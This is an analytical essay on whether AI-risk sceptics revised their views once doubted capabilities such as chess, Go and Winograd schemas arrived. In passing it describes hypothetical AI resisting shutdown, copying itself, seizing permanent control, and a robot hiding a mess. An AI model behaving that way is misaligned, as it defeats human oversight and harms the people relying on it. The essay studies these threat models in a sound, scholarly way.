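# Whether people who doubted AI's abilities changed their views on its risks once those abilities arrived

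## How a doubt about what machines can do becomes a reason not to worry

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Most of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A looser term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), covers AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The subject reached ordinary politics in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on extinction risk whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited researcher in computer science. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, invoked it when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*,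 point out that Guterres presented a disputed view as that of experts in general. Experts disagree about whether very capable AI would be dangerous and whether it is coming at all.

Many people who dismissed the danger from AI did so because they thought it was not coming. They usually pointed to something computers could not do, such as hold a conversation, pass an exam, write software or prove a theorem. Computers can now do all four. We can check dated public statements to see whether these people then changed their minds about the danger. A few terms with fixed meanings make this easier.

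A *milestone* is a task that someone named before any machine could do it, and whose completion has a date. It can be a single event, such as a match against a champion, or a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A *capability doubt* is a dated public claim that machines cannot do something, or will not for a long time. A *risk dismissal* is a public claim that AI poses no serious danger to humanity as a whole, or none worth attention now. It is *dependent* when its stated reason is a capability doubt.

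### The steps of the argument

A dependent dismissal, written out, runs like this:

1. For AI to cause a catastrophe, machines would need some ability, such as general reasoning or long-range planning.
2. Machines lack that ability and will lack it for decades.
3. So people can ignore the risk for now.

Doubt about what machines can do is not quite enough to justify not worrying. The argument also has to assume that safety work would be useless today, or that enough time will remain once the ability is in sight. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, stated this assumption openly in a 2015 interview, when he compared designing specific safeguards for AGI to trying "to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the remark in its survey of such arguments. An earlier survey, also titled *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy,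 2021), gives the standard reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines do, in which case a long wait is a reason to start work on them now.

Most people who publicly dismiss AI's risks rely mainly on the claim that machines lack the ability, and don't mention lead time. That claim has three versions, and different events refute each one.

A claim that machines will never do something is refuted if a machine does it once, at any date and by any method. Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" is an early example, at least as later sceptics have used it. Some versions of the claim, however, could not be refuted by any milestone. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, as Fisher and Severini present them, hold that intelligence arises only from biology. Someone with that view can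 watch a machine do everything a person does and still deny that it thinks. But the view gives little reason for calm, because a machine that merely imitated strategic planning could do the same damage as one that really planned. Yampolskiy similarly points out that the arguments for AI risk do not require machines to be conscious.

A doubter who says "not for decades" can be proved wrong only if the ability arrives early, and only if they gave some idea of the date. Yampolskiy describes a common version of this claim, that superintelligence is hundreds or even thousands of years away. Many milestones short of superintelligence can pass without disproving it, although each may make it less plausible. Forecasts with numbers are easier to check. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who argues that technological growth always levels off, used a fitted curve to forecast that internet use would settle at around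 72%. Fisher and Severini compare this with a current US figure of about 92%, and add that Modis had offered the forecast as notional.

The doubt "not by this method" concerns how machines could gain an ability. It matters a good deal now because most recent milestones have come from large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems, which learn by predicting text. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance" where good information about the desired outcome is missing. Only a success by the method in question refutes this kind of doubt. If the successful system combines a language model with a search program or a proof checker, both sides can argue about which part was responsible. A doubt about method supports dismissing the risks only when combined with the claim that no other method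 is close, since a researcher can think language models are a dead end and still expect AGI soon from another method.

### What a milestone should do to an estimate of risk

The argument has a simple numerical form, in which the catastrophe at issue is one that only sufficiently able systems could cause:

chance of catastrophe = chance that able systems arrive × chance of catastrophe if they do

Suppose a doubter sees a 2% chance that able systems will arrive in some period, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, or one in 500. Real sceptics have given similar figures. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report 0.12% by 2100 from a group made up mainly of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

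If a milestone then persuades the doubter that capable systems are 50% likely, the total becomes 50% × 10%, or 5%. The doubter has learned nothing bad about how such machines would behave. The whole 25-fold rise comes from no longer thinking that capable systems are unlikely.

To hold the total at 0.2%, the doubter has to cut the chance of catastrophe given capable systems from 10% to 0.4%, since 50% × 0.4% = 0.2%. That is also a factor of 25. The cut could be justified if, for example, the systems that reached the milestone turned out to be more obedient than anyone had feared, or easier to inspect. The same event would then bear on both figures. But this is an argument about control, which the doubter didn't need before and which requires its own evidence. Someone who reports the same total without such evidence has either failed to update or never calculated the total this way.

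Not every milestone deserves such a response. How much it deserves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the milestone if able systems are on their way in the period, divided by its probability if they are not. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, so a ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 3 to 98, or a chance of about 3%, and the total goes from 0.2% to 0.3%. A doubter who barely changes their estimate after that milestone is reasoning correctly. Getting from 2% to 50% in one step takes a ratio of 49, and few single events are such strong evidence. Ten independent milestones with a ratio of 1.5 each would also be enough, but successive feats by the same kind of system are not independent.

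Some events would not change a given person's estimate of a risk. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster, Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Eve thinks there is a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her estimate of catastrophe would still be 3% if that happened, so the question has zero value of information for her.

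Much of the argument after a milestone is about the size of this ratio, and the best guide to it is what the doubter said beforehand. Someone who had called a task the mark of real intelligence had in effect given it a high ratio. If they call the same task weak evidence once a machine has done it, they are giving up their earlier claim, whether or not they say so.

### Which dismissals a milestone can touch

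An AI milestone can weaken a dismissal of AI risk only if that dismissal rests on a doubt about what AI can do, and many do not. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists more than thirty objections to AI risk in the 2021 survey, in six groups: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Because he groups them by topic, objections that depend on doubts about capability are mixed with ones that do not. The table instead sorts some of the main objections by whether they depend on such doubts.

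| Reason for dismissing the risk | Does it depend on a capability doubt? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is too far off | Yes | Early arrival, or rapid progress towards it |
| Current methods offer no obvious path to AGI | Yes | Continued success by those methods |
| Superintelligence or self-improvement is impossible | Yes | Any system that achieves it |
| AI cannot generate novel plans | Yes | Original work by a machine |
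| People can always turn it off | In part | A system that evades shutdown or copies itself |
| AI can be just a tool | In part | Wide use of systems that act on their own |
| A drive for control has to be programmed in | No | Such behaviour in systems nobody built to have it |
| Superintelligence would be benevolent | No | Capable systems that behave badly |
| Smarter beings deserve to replace humanity | No | Nothing a machine does; it is a judgement of value |

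The middle rows are less straightforward. "People can always turn it off" is reassuring only if the machine cannot anticipate the attempt, so it depends on an unstated doubt about the machine's abilities. Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are already hard to switch off, even though they are far from intelligent. Another objection on the list holds that a machine as capable as the worriers describe would understand what people meant and would not make stupid mistakes. Anyone who believes this should find each advance in machine comprehension reassuring.

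Authors do not always say which reason their conclusion depends on. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall scepticism about both an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and large-scale loss of control. It is unclear from the passage Yampolskiy quotes whether the panel doubted loss of control because it doubted the explosion, or would have doubted it anyway.

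Both surveys come from committed opponents of the views they collect. The earlier one compares some of those views to climate denial and rebuts most objections in a few sentences, so it is more useful as a list of objections than as a judgment on them. In it, Yampolskiy writes that people who think superintelligence impossible will typically agree that it could be harmful if it did exist. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat this and add that "skepticism of possibilities is also skepticism of related risks". Neither survey cites a poll of sceptics to support the claim. If it is true, people who dismissed a risk because they doubted the ability should tend to stop dismissing it once the ability arrives, which can be checked against a dated record of their statements.

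### Two answers about ability and three about risk

When AI reaches a milestone that an author had doubted, the author has *conceded* if they grant that the doubt was wrong, and *discounted* if they say that what happened is not what they had doubted. Discounting may be fair, as when a system passes a test because it had already seen the questions. It may also reflect the old habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it.

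A dismissal of risk is *withdrawn* when the author says it was mistaken or now calls the risk serious. It is *shifted* when the author still dismisses the risk, but for a reason not given before the milestone, and *kept* when the reasons are ones the author had already given. Any of these outcomes can accompany any answer about what machines can do. For example, a person can concede that machines now converse but keep the dismissal because it always rested on another reason too, and someone who insists that chatbots understand nothing can still come to fear them.

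Whether an author has shifted to a new reason for dismissing the risk or kept an old one depends on whether they had published the later reason before the milestone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that the wish to dominate is a product of evolution and that "there is no reason to build these drives into our AI systems". Yampolskiy quoted this in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so if LeCun dismisses the risk on that ground after ChatGPT, he has kept his earlier reason. If another author had written before 2022 only that machines would never converse, and then adopted the argument about drives in 2023, that would be a shift, even if others had been making the argument for years.

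The check establishes who said what and when, but not who is right, since a new reason may be better than the old one. It can also miss reasons that authors held for years without publishing. And someone who once published ten reasons for dismissing the risks can keep dismissing them through almost any run of events, because at least one of the ten will still hold. So it matters which reason the author relied on at the time, as well as which ones appear in the text.

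### How experts defend forecasts that failed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock gathered good evidence on how experts in another field behave in this position. He spent almost twenty years collecting some 28,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each expert in the basic exercise divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying as it was. Tetlock then compared the points with what happened and found that the experts did barely better than an equal split among the three outcomes would have done.

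When a forecast failed, the experts seldom said that their theory was wrong. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, reports that they typically said that events almost went their way, that theirs was the right mistake to make, or that they would be proved right later. In a review of Tetlock's book, reposted by Swanson (2005) in *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting*, Louis Menand adds that experts claimed to be "just off on timing" or blindsided by an improbable event. Any of these excuses can be true in a given case, but they are suspect as a group because people used them selectively. Collins notes that experts often asked for credit for a near miss, but almost nobody offered the same credit to a rival. Tetlock also tried adjusting the scoring to allow for such excuses, and the weaker forecasters still scored worse.

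Someone who said that AI risk deserved no attention because capable machines were decades away gives up their whole stated reason if they later say "I was only off on timing," since that reason was a claim about timing. The same defense is more reasonable from a political forecaster who expected a regime to fall in five years and saw it fall in fifteen, because the forecaster may still have understood the regime quite well.

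Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their estimates when events surprised them. He sorted them into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand theories. According to Collins, foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have under the rules of probability, and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. If the doubter who should go from 2% to 50% moved in the same proportions, a fox would stop near 30% and a hedgehog near 11%. Their totals would be about 3% and 1.1%, instead of the correct 5%. So we should expect even the better forecasters to change their minds only modestly after a large surprise.

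Many of the experts also later remembered giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had given. So a doubter's own account of what they used to think is poor evidence without the original text.

None of this applies only to doubters. Tetlock found that optimists did no better than pessimists, and a person who has predicted catastrophe for years can just as easily claim to have been wrong only about the timing. Collins reports an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan, who says that Tetlock's questions were hard and that the experts would have looked better on easier ones.

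### What a record of public statements leaves out

Caplan's objection also applies to any collection of failed doubts about AI. People remember the doubts that were proved wrong, and rarely credit someone who correctly predicted in 2015 that a certain product would not work. A list of milestones includes only cases in which the doubters were wrong, so it can't show how often doubters are wrong in general.

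Famous people take up too much of the record as well, because journalists seek their views and others preserve what they say. Their judgement may also be unrepresentative. Tetlock found that the qualities the media most prize in pundits are the opposite of those that best indicate good judgement. The New Yorker reports a related finding from the same book, that pundits who give more interesting interviews get more coverage, though being interesting is only weakly related to being accurate. Less quotable researchers may change their minds in quite different ways, and only surveys can pick this up.

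An author who argued against worrying about AI risk in 2016 and has published nothing on it since is harder still to classify. They may have changed their mind, lost interest, or not been invited to return to the subject. Such authors fit under none of the three headings, so any count of the three covers only people who kept discussing AI risk publicly.

Finally, people's views lose their qualifications when others cite them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite the roboticist Alan Winfield for the argument that current methods may not lead to AGI, but mention only in a footnote that he thought caution and preparation important. Another footnote, attached to the remark that sceptics feel there is plenty of time to prepare, cites the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Their survey covers people who doubt the risk, but Shah's 2019 estimate of a 90% chance that things go well by default leaves a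 10% chance that they do not.

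## Chess and Go, 1965 to 2016

Chess was one of the first tasks on which well-known people made claims about machines with dates attached and were later challenged over them. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until May 1997, almost forty years after his forecast. Doubters in the 1960s built their case on overoptimistic forecasts like Simon's.

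Many early researchers believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a 1983 account quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). As late as 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. For people with this view, a computer champion would have been very strong evidence that AGI was close.

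### Dreyfus's case against chess programs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, studying the prospects for thinking machines. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He checked Simon's forecast against the results so far. A program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

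His explanation began with the fact that each move in chess allows many replies, and each reply many more, so there are far too many sequences for a machine to examine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated in 1950 that there were at least 10^120 possible games. A program therefore has to ignore most moves, and Simon's group hoped to discover the rules of thumb that chess masters use to do this.

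Dreyfus doubted that masters used such rules. In a transcript of a player thinking aloud, he saw that the player first noticed an undefended rook, which he called "zeroing in", and only then worked through particular moves, which he called "counting out". Computers could count out, but he argued that zeroing in depended on a vague awareness of the whole board that players never turn into rules. Any attempt to write the rules down would be circular. For example, a program needs a definition of danger. Whether a piece is in danger can depend on whether a forced mate is possible, but to define that, the programmer must already know which pieces are in danger.

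Dreyfus listed chess and Go together as "uncomputable" games. He wrote that significant progress on such tasks would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing example. He was doubting a method, though a very broad one, and he gave no date. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, point out that he also thought a digital computer could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which chess has. So he was claiming that good chess was out of reach in practice.

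### Mac Hack, 1967

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written there. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the game database entry for *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Mac Hack was the first program to play in a human tournament and earn an official rating.

A computing newsletter reprinted the game alongside Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. He replied that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about the remark, which was in the present tense, but he had also used the poor state of chess programs as evidence that computers were near the limit of what they could do. Papert (1968) challenged him on this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. If Dreyfus thought Mac Hack insignificant because it was not a world champion, Papert argued, then he was only denying that machines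 would be superhuman, and had no grounds for mocking researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence. If he thought it significant, his method of identifying the limit had already failed.

Another of Papert's objections mattered more in the long run. He argued that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

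In 1972 Dreyfus expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. In it he admitted losing to Mac Hack, described himself as a very weak player, and wrote that the program had since stopped improving, as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought he had made the admission "a trifle gracelessly".

Journalists later exaggerated Dreyfus's doubt. According to Martin and Williams, *Newsweek* reported in 1997 that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He had written only that a program lost to a child in 1960.

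### Deep Blue, 1997

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It handled the rapidly growing number of possible moves largely through speed, examining about 200 million positions a second. It scored each position it reached and chose its moves by comparing the scores.

Deep Blue also stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of them came up, it checked what the grandmaster had played and how the game had ended, and gave a bonus to moves with a good record. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus overlooked this possibility, since the machine drew on expert judgement that no expert had to state as a rule. They may give it too much weight, and Papert had been right to ask about capacity. A stored game helps only while the position has occurred before, which is mostly in the opening, and after that Deep Blue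 had to search.

The next day Dreyfus appeared on the American news programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dreyfus said everybody had known that computers would eventually win, because chess is "a completely isolated domain" where a machine can win by calculation. He thought the match had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent in the everyday world. Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts. Dreyfus replied that for 35 years he had put up with the story that he had said computers could never play chess. He said he had held from the beginning that they could in principle play at world-champion level.

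His account is about half right. In 1965 he had classed chess as a formal game, independent of anything outside the board. His view of chess as an isolated domain therefore predated Deep Blue's win, and he had some justification for discounting that win. But he had also written that a chess program built on rules of thumb would meet limits "of principle rather than simply of practice", and he left that out on television.

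After Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would not challenge the best players for many years. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he counted himself among the many people whom the rematch had "proved wrong".

Dennett also asked Dreyfus to name tasks that would always be beyond Cog, a robot that Dennett and others were building at MIT. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if it worked by following symbolic rules, but that a computer simulating the brain's neurons might well be intelligent. This sounds much narrower than a doubt about digital computers in general. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus meant the same thing in 1965, when he used "digital computer" loosely for the programming methods of the time, and judges his criticisms of those methods largely correct. The systems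 that later learned to converse were neural networks, so they did not refute the narrower doubt.

### Go, 1997 to 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last longer. The more serious obstacle for programs was judging who was ahead. A chess program can get a rough idea by adding up the values of the remaining pieces, but every Go stone is worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on stones far across the board. Nobody could write a simple formula for scoring a position, so faster search alone did not help much.

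Two months after Deep Blue's win, George Johnson reported in the *New York Times* that Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go. Johnson wrote that such a win would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

In the 2000s, programmers found a substitute for the missing formula for judging a Go position. In Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom helped to develop, the program plays many partly random games from a position to the end and counts how often each side wins. By 2014 Coulom's program Crazy Stone could beat a professional who gave it a four-stone head start. That year Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom, for an article in *Wired*, when a program would win without a head start. Coulom said maybe ten years, and added that he did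 not like making predictions.

It took less than two. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo combined tree search with two kinds of neural network. A policy network, which first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, picked out the few moves worth considering. A value network, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

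AlphaGo's policy network did roughly what Dreyfus had called "zeroing in", and it learned to do so from examples rather than hand-written rules. Dreyfus had a good case that programmers would not capture this skill in explicit rules, but he was wrong that it would take a different kind of computer, since AlphaGo ran on digital ones. AlphaGo is therefore a better test of his 1965 argument than Deep Blue, which won with much less of this skill.

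| Forecast | What the forecaster expected | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion | Within 10 years | Over 39 years |
| McDermott, 1996: computers challenge the best chess players | Many years | About 1 year |
| Hut, 1997: computer beats humans at Go | Perhaps 100 years or more | Under 19 years |
| Coulom, 2014: top-level Go without a head start | Perhaps 10 years | About 2 years |

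Simon's prediction took about four times as long to come true as he forecast, while Hut's and Coulom's took about a fifth as long. Coulom, who built Go programs, was off by about the same factor as Hut, who did not. These are only a few famous misses, but they show that people in the field made large errors in both directions.

### Tesler's observation

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Xerox and Apple, said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. He was describing the habit of deciding that a task requires less intelligence once a machine can do it.

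People may discount a computer's chess moves to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's technical adviser, told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that, as Kasparov saw it, people would call a hidden opponent's moves intelligent if a curtain opened to reveal a human being, but would call the same moves number crunching if it revealed a computer. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Dennett suggested that people dislike the idea that their own brains are machines.

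McDermott disputed the complaint that Deep Blue only searches "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of smaller operations that are not intelligent, as the operations of single neurons presumably are not. The workings of a truly intelligent computer would therefore look just as blind. He added that grandmasters can't settle the matter by reporting that they don't search millions of positions, because people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

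But McDermott also thought Deep Blue had very little intelligence because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. This supports a kinder explanation of the habit Tesler described, that people change their view of a task because they have learned something about it. Before 1997 it was reasonable to wonder whether a machine would need general intelligence to beat the champion. Deep Blue showed that it did not, which was a good reason to think less of chess as a test. Even Dennett called chess programming an offshoot from the most interesting work in AI, largely for Dreyfus's reasons.

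This defence is stronger for chess than for Go. Deep Blue could only play chess, but AlphaGo's learning method carried over to other games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Anyone who dismissed AlphaGo as another board-game program overlooked its learning method, which was the part most relevant to AGI.

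The defence that a task needed less intelligence than expected weakens each time the same person uses it. Someone who has to say this about task after task has evidence that they are bad at judging what tasks require, so they should be less sure that the remaining tasks, including the dangerous ones, are far off.

### Did these doubts concern danger?

The people who doubted that programs would master chess and Go mostly did not connect those doubts to AI's risks. Hut and Coulom were estimating when a program would win at a board game, and neither offered the estimate as a reason for calm about AI. McDermott's 1996 forecast was about chess. Dreyfus wrote his 1965 report to criticize what he saw as wasted effort and a mistaken picture of the mind. Chess and Go therefore show how people respond when AI reaches a milestone, but they provide little evidence about whether people revise their views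 on risk.

Simon's failed forecast later became part of an argument about risk. Muehlhauser studied the early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder investigating potential risks from advanced AI. He had encountered the view that current projections were probably too optimistic, given AI's history of hype. He found that the worst of the hype was over by about 1973, and that people often exaggerate it in retelling.

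In 1968, Papert expected robots to bring grave social and psychological problems, and he called it cowardice to respond to advances in computing with assurances that computers could go no further. He saw that doubts about machines could become an excuse for not preparing, though he was not writing about extinction.

Dreyfus came closest to dismissing AI's risks because he doubted its abilities. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had written that machines set to improve themselves might do so at an accelerating pace and be hard to restrain. In 1972 Dreyfus answered such warnings by saying that AI was still only a promise. He put it more bluntly in *The Black Knight of A.I.*, a 1985 profile in the magazine Science 85, saying that scientists mislead people when they claim that computers will soon be smarter than us "and then we'll have to worry about how to control them". He believed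 that computers would never think, because nobody would find a rigorous set of rules for how people think, and he suspected that researchers would stop trying within twenty years.

Dreyfus dismissed the danger of AI because he doubted that computers could acquire everyday understanding. He regarded chess as cut off from everyday life, so neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo could refute that reason on its own. Nobody on the NewsHour asked him about danger, so his answers there do not show whether he still dismissed it.

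## Dismissals of superintelligence between 2014 and 2020

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea of existential risk from AI to a wide audience. Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, since both would help it reach the goal. He thought that if it were far more capable than people, it could take control permanently without malice towards them. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking publicly warned about AI the same year, and reporters began asking AI researchers whether they were worried too.

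Between 2014 and 2020, many people played down the danger of superintelligence, including Yann LeCun, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and, in a 2018 book, the psychologist Steven Pinker. The claims of Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks are easier to check than most, because between them they gave rough dates, ran a survey, named warning signs and published forecasts.

### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

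Ng helped found Google's deep-learning team and by 2015 was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. In an interview early that year, now available as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, so far off that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

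Andrew Ng repeatedly compared fears of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At a machine-learning conference in December 2015, he used Alpha Centauri instead, according to Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). He used the Mars version again on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol. Fortune (2016) reports that he accepted robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, but thought they weren't even close. He didn't object to committees on the subject as long as he didn't have to sit on one. A year later, he told an audience at Stanford that he saw no clear path to sentient AI, and that talk of evil robots distracted people from the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

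Ng claimed that dangerous AI was centuries away and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. The second claim was already doubtful, because researchers could study some safety problems on existing systems, which they could not do for overcrowding on Mars. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, listed several such problems, including a cleaning robot that learns to hide a mess instead of clearing it up.

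After ChatGPT's release, Ng conceded more about AI's abilities but not about its risks. In June 2023 he talked with Geoffrey Hinton and reported that they both thought AI models understand the world. But when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, he replied that the existential risks he thought of were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that people should build AI faster because it would help with all three.

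Late in 2023, Ng described an experiment in which he told GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it could call a function that would start a nuclear war. He then asked it to reduce carbon emissions and pointed out that humans cause most of them. He varied the wording, but the model never called the function and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. Ng took this as a sign that methods for making AI safe were working.

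In 2015 he had argued that capable machines were far off, and by the end of 2023 he was also arguing that people could control the systems they had. This second argument is the right kind for someone who no longer thinks capable machines are centuries off, and GPT-4's behaviour is some evidence for it. But the test was easy, because the fatal option was labelled and the model had no other way to do harm. Bostrom worries about systems much more capable than GPT-4, which might find harmful steps that no tester had thought to label.

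### Oren Etzioni asks the experts

Etzioni (2014), then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, gave one reason not to be afraid of AI in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI*. He argued that the frightening stories confuse intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a smart computer will form its own goals and have its own will. His argument is not mainly a doubt about what machines can do, although a machine that pursued its own goals would be evidence against it.

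Bostrom had used surveys of AI researchers to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. Etzioni thought these surveys were unreliable, so in 2016 he ran his own. He wrote to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, senior researchers honoured by the field's main society, quoting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asking when they thought "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%.

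| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that over 92% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline of his article in MIT Technology Review was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

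Allan Dafoe, who studies the politics of AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that he had not asked the researchers he surveyed whether superintelligence was a threat. They also said he had ignored what made Bostrom's book influential, its explanation of why superintelligence could go badly and why people should start on the problem early. Bostrom had written that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close. Survey respondents could likewise think superintelligence was far off and still worry about it. AI Impacts notes that Russell, one of the best-known scientists worried about AI, had himself answered "more than 25 years".

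The answer "more than 25 years" is also too broad. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same answer as one who expected it in 2500, though only the second had much reason to put the subject off. Six of the 80 expected superintelligence by 2041, which is a lot of experts if it might be catastrophic.

The survey's forecasts have held up so far, though. None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and when that period ended in 2026, no machine met Bostrom's definition. Progress since 2016 may well have made the answers "never" and "more than 25 years" less plausible, but neither has been proven wrong yet.

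### The least impressive thing a machine couldn't do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. In October 2017 he published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay about why people might never agree that it was time to act. It starts with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% when two actors sat with them and pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building, and that nothing would make it socially acceptable to act on AGI in the same way.

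Yudkowsky also told a story about a conference panel of famous AI researchers. Most of them agreed that AGI was very far off, while two kept quiet. He stood up and asked for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, sounding much less sure than they had about AGI. They named the Winograd schema and a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any.

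A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The table didn't fit in the car because it was too small", "it" refers to the car. Replacing "small" with "large" makes "it" refer to the table. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so a program has to use, or at least appear to use, knowledge about tables and cars. With two possible answers, guessing scores 50%, and the panellist noted that the best programs had recently scored between 50% and 60%. He was confident they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years.

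The prediction that programs would not reach 80% on the Winograd Schema Challenge by the deadline was correct, though not by much. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that a new result was higher than expected but still below 80%, with about a year left. In November 2019, after the deadline, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported a score of 90.1% on the standard set of problems. Two of the test's inventors later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepted that machines had beaten the test.

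Neither they nor Sakaguchi's team accepted that machines had acquired common sense. Programs can often pick the right noun because certain words tend to appear together in text. Sakaguchi's team wrote a much larger set of problems and removed those with obvious clues of this kind, and the best program's score fell to 79%, compared with 94% for people. Even ChatGPT got the sentence about the table wrong in an example that circulated in early 2023, answering that the table was too small, and then that a smaller car might help. So there were fair grounds for discounting the result in 2019, though they are weaker now that ordinary chatbots seldom get such questions wrong.

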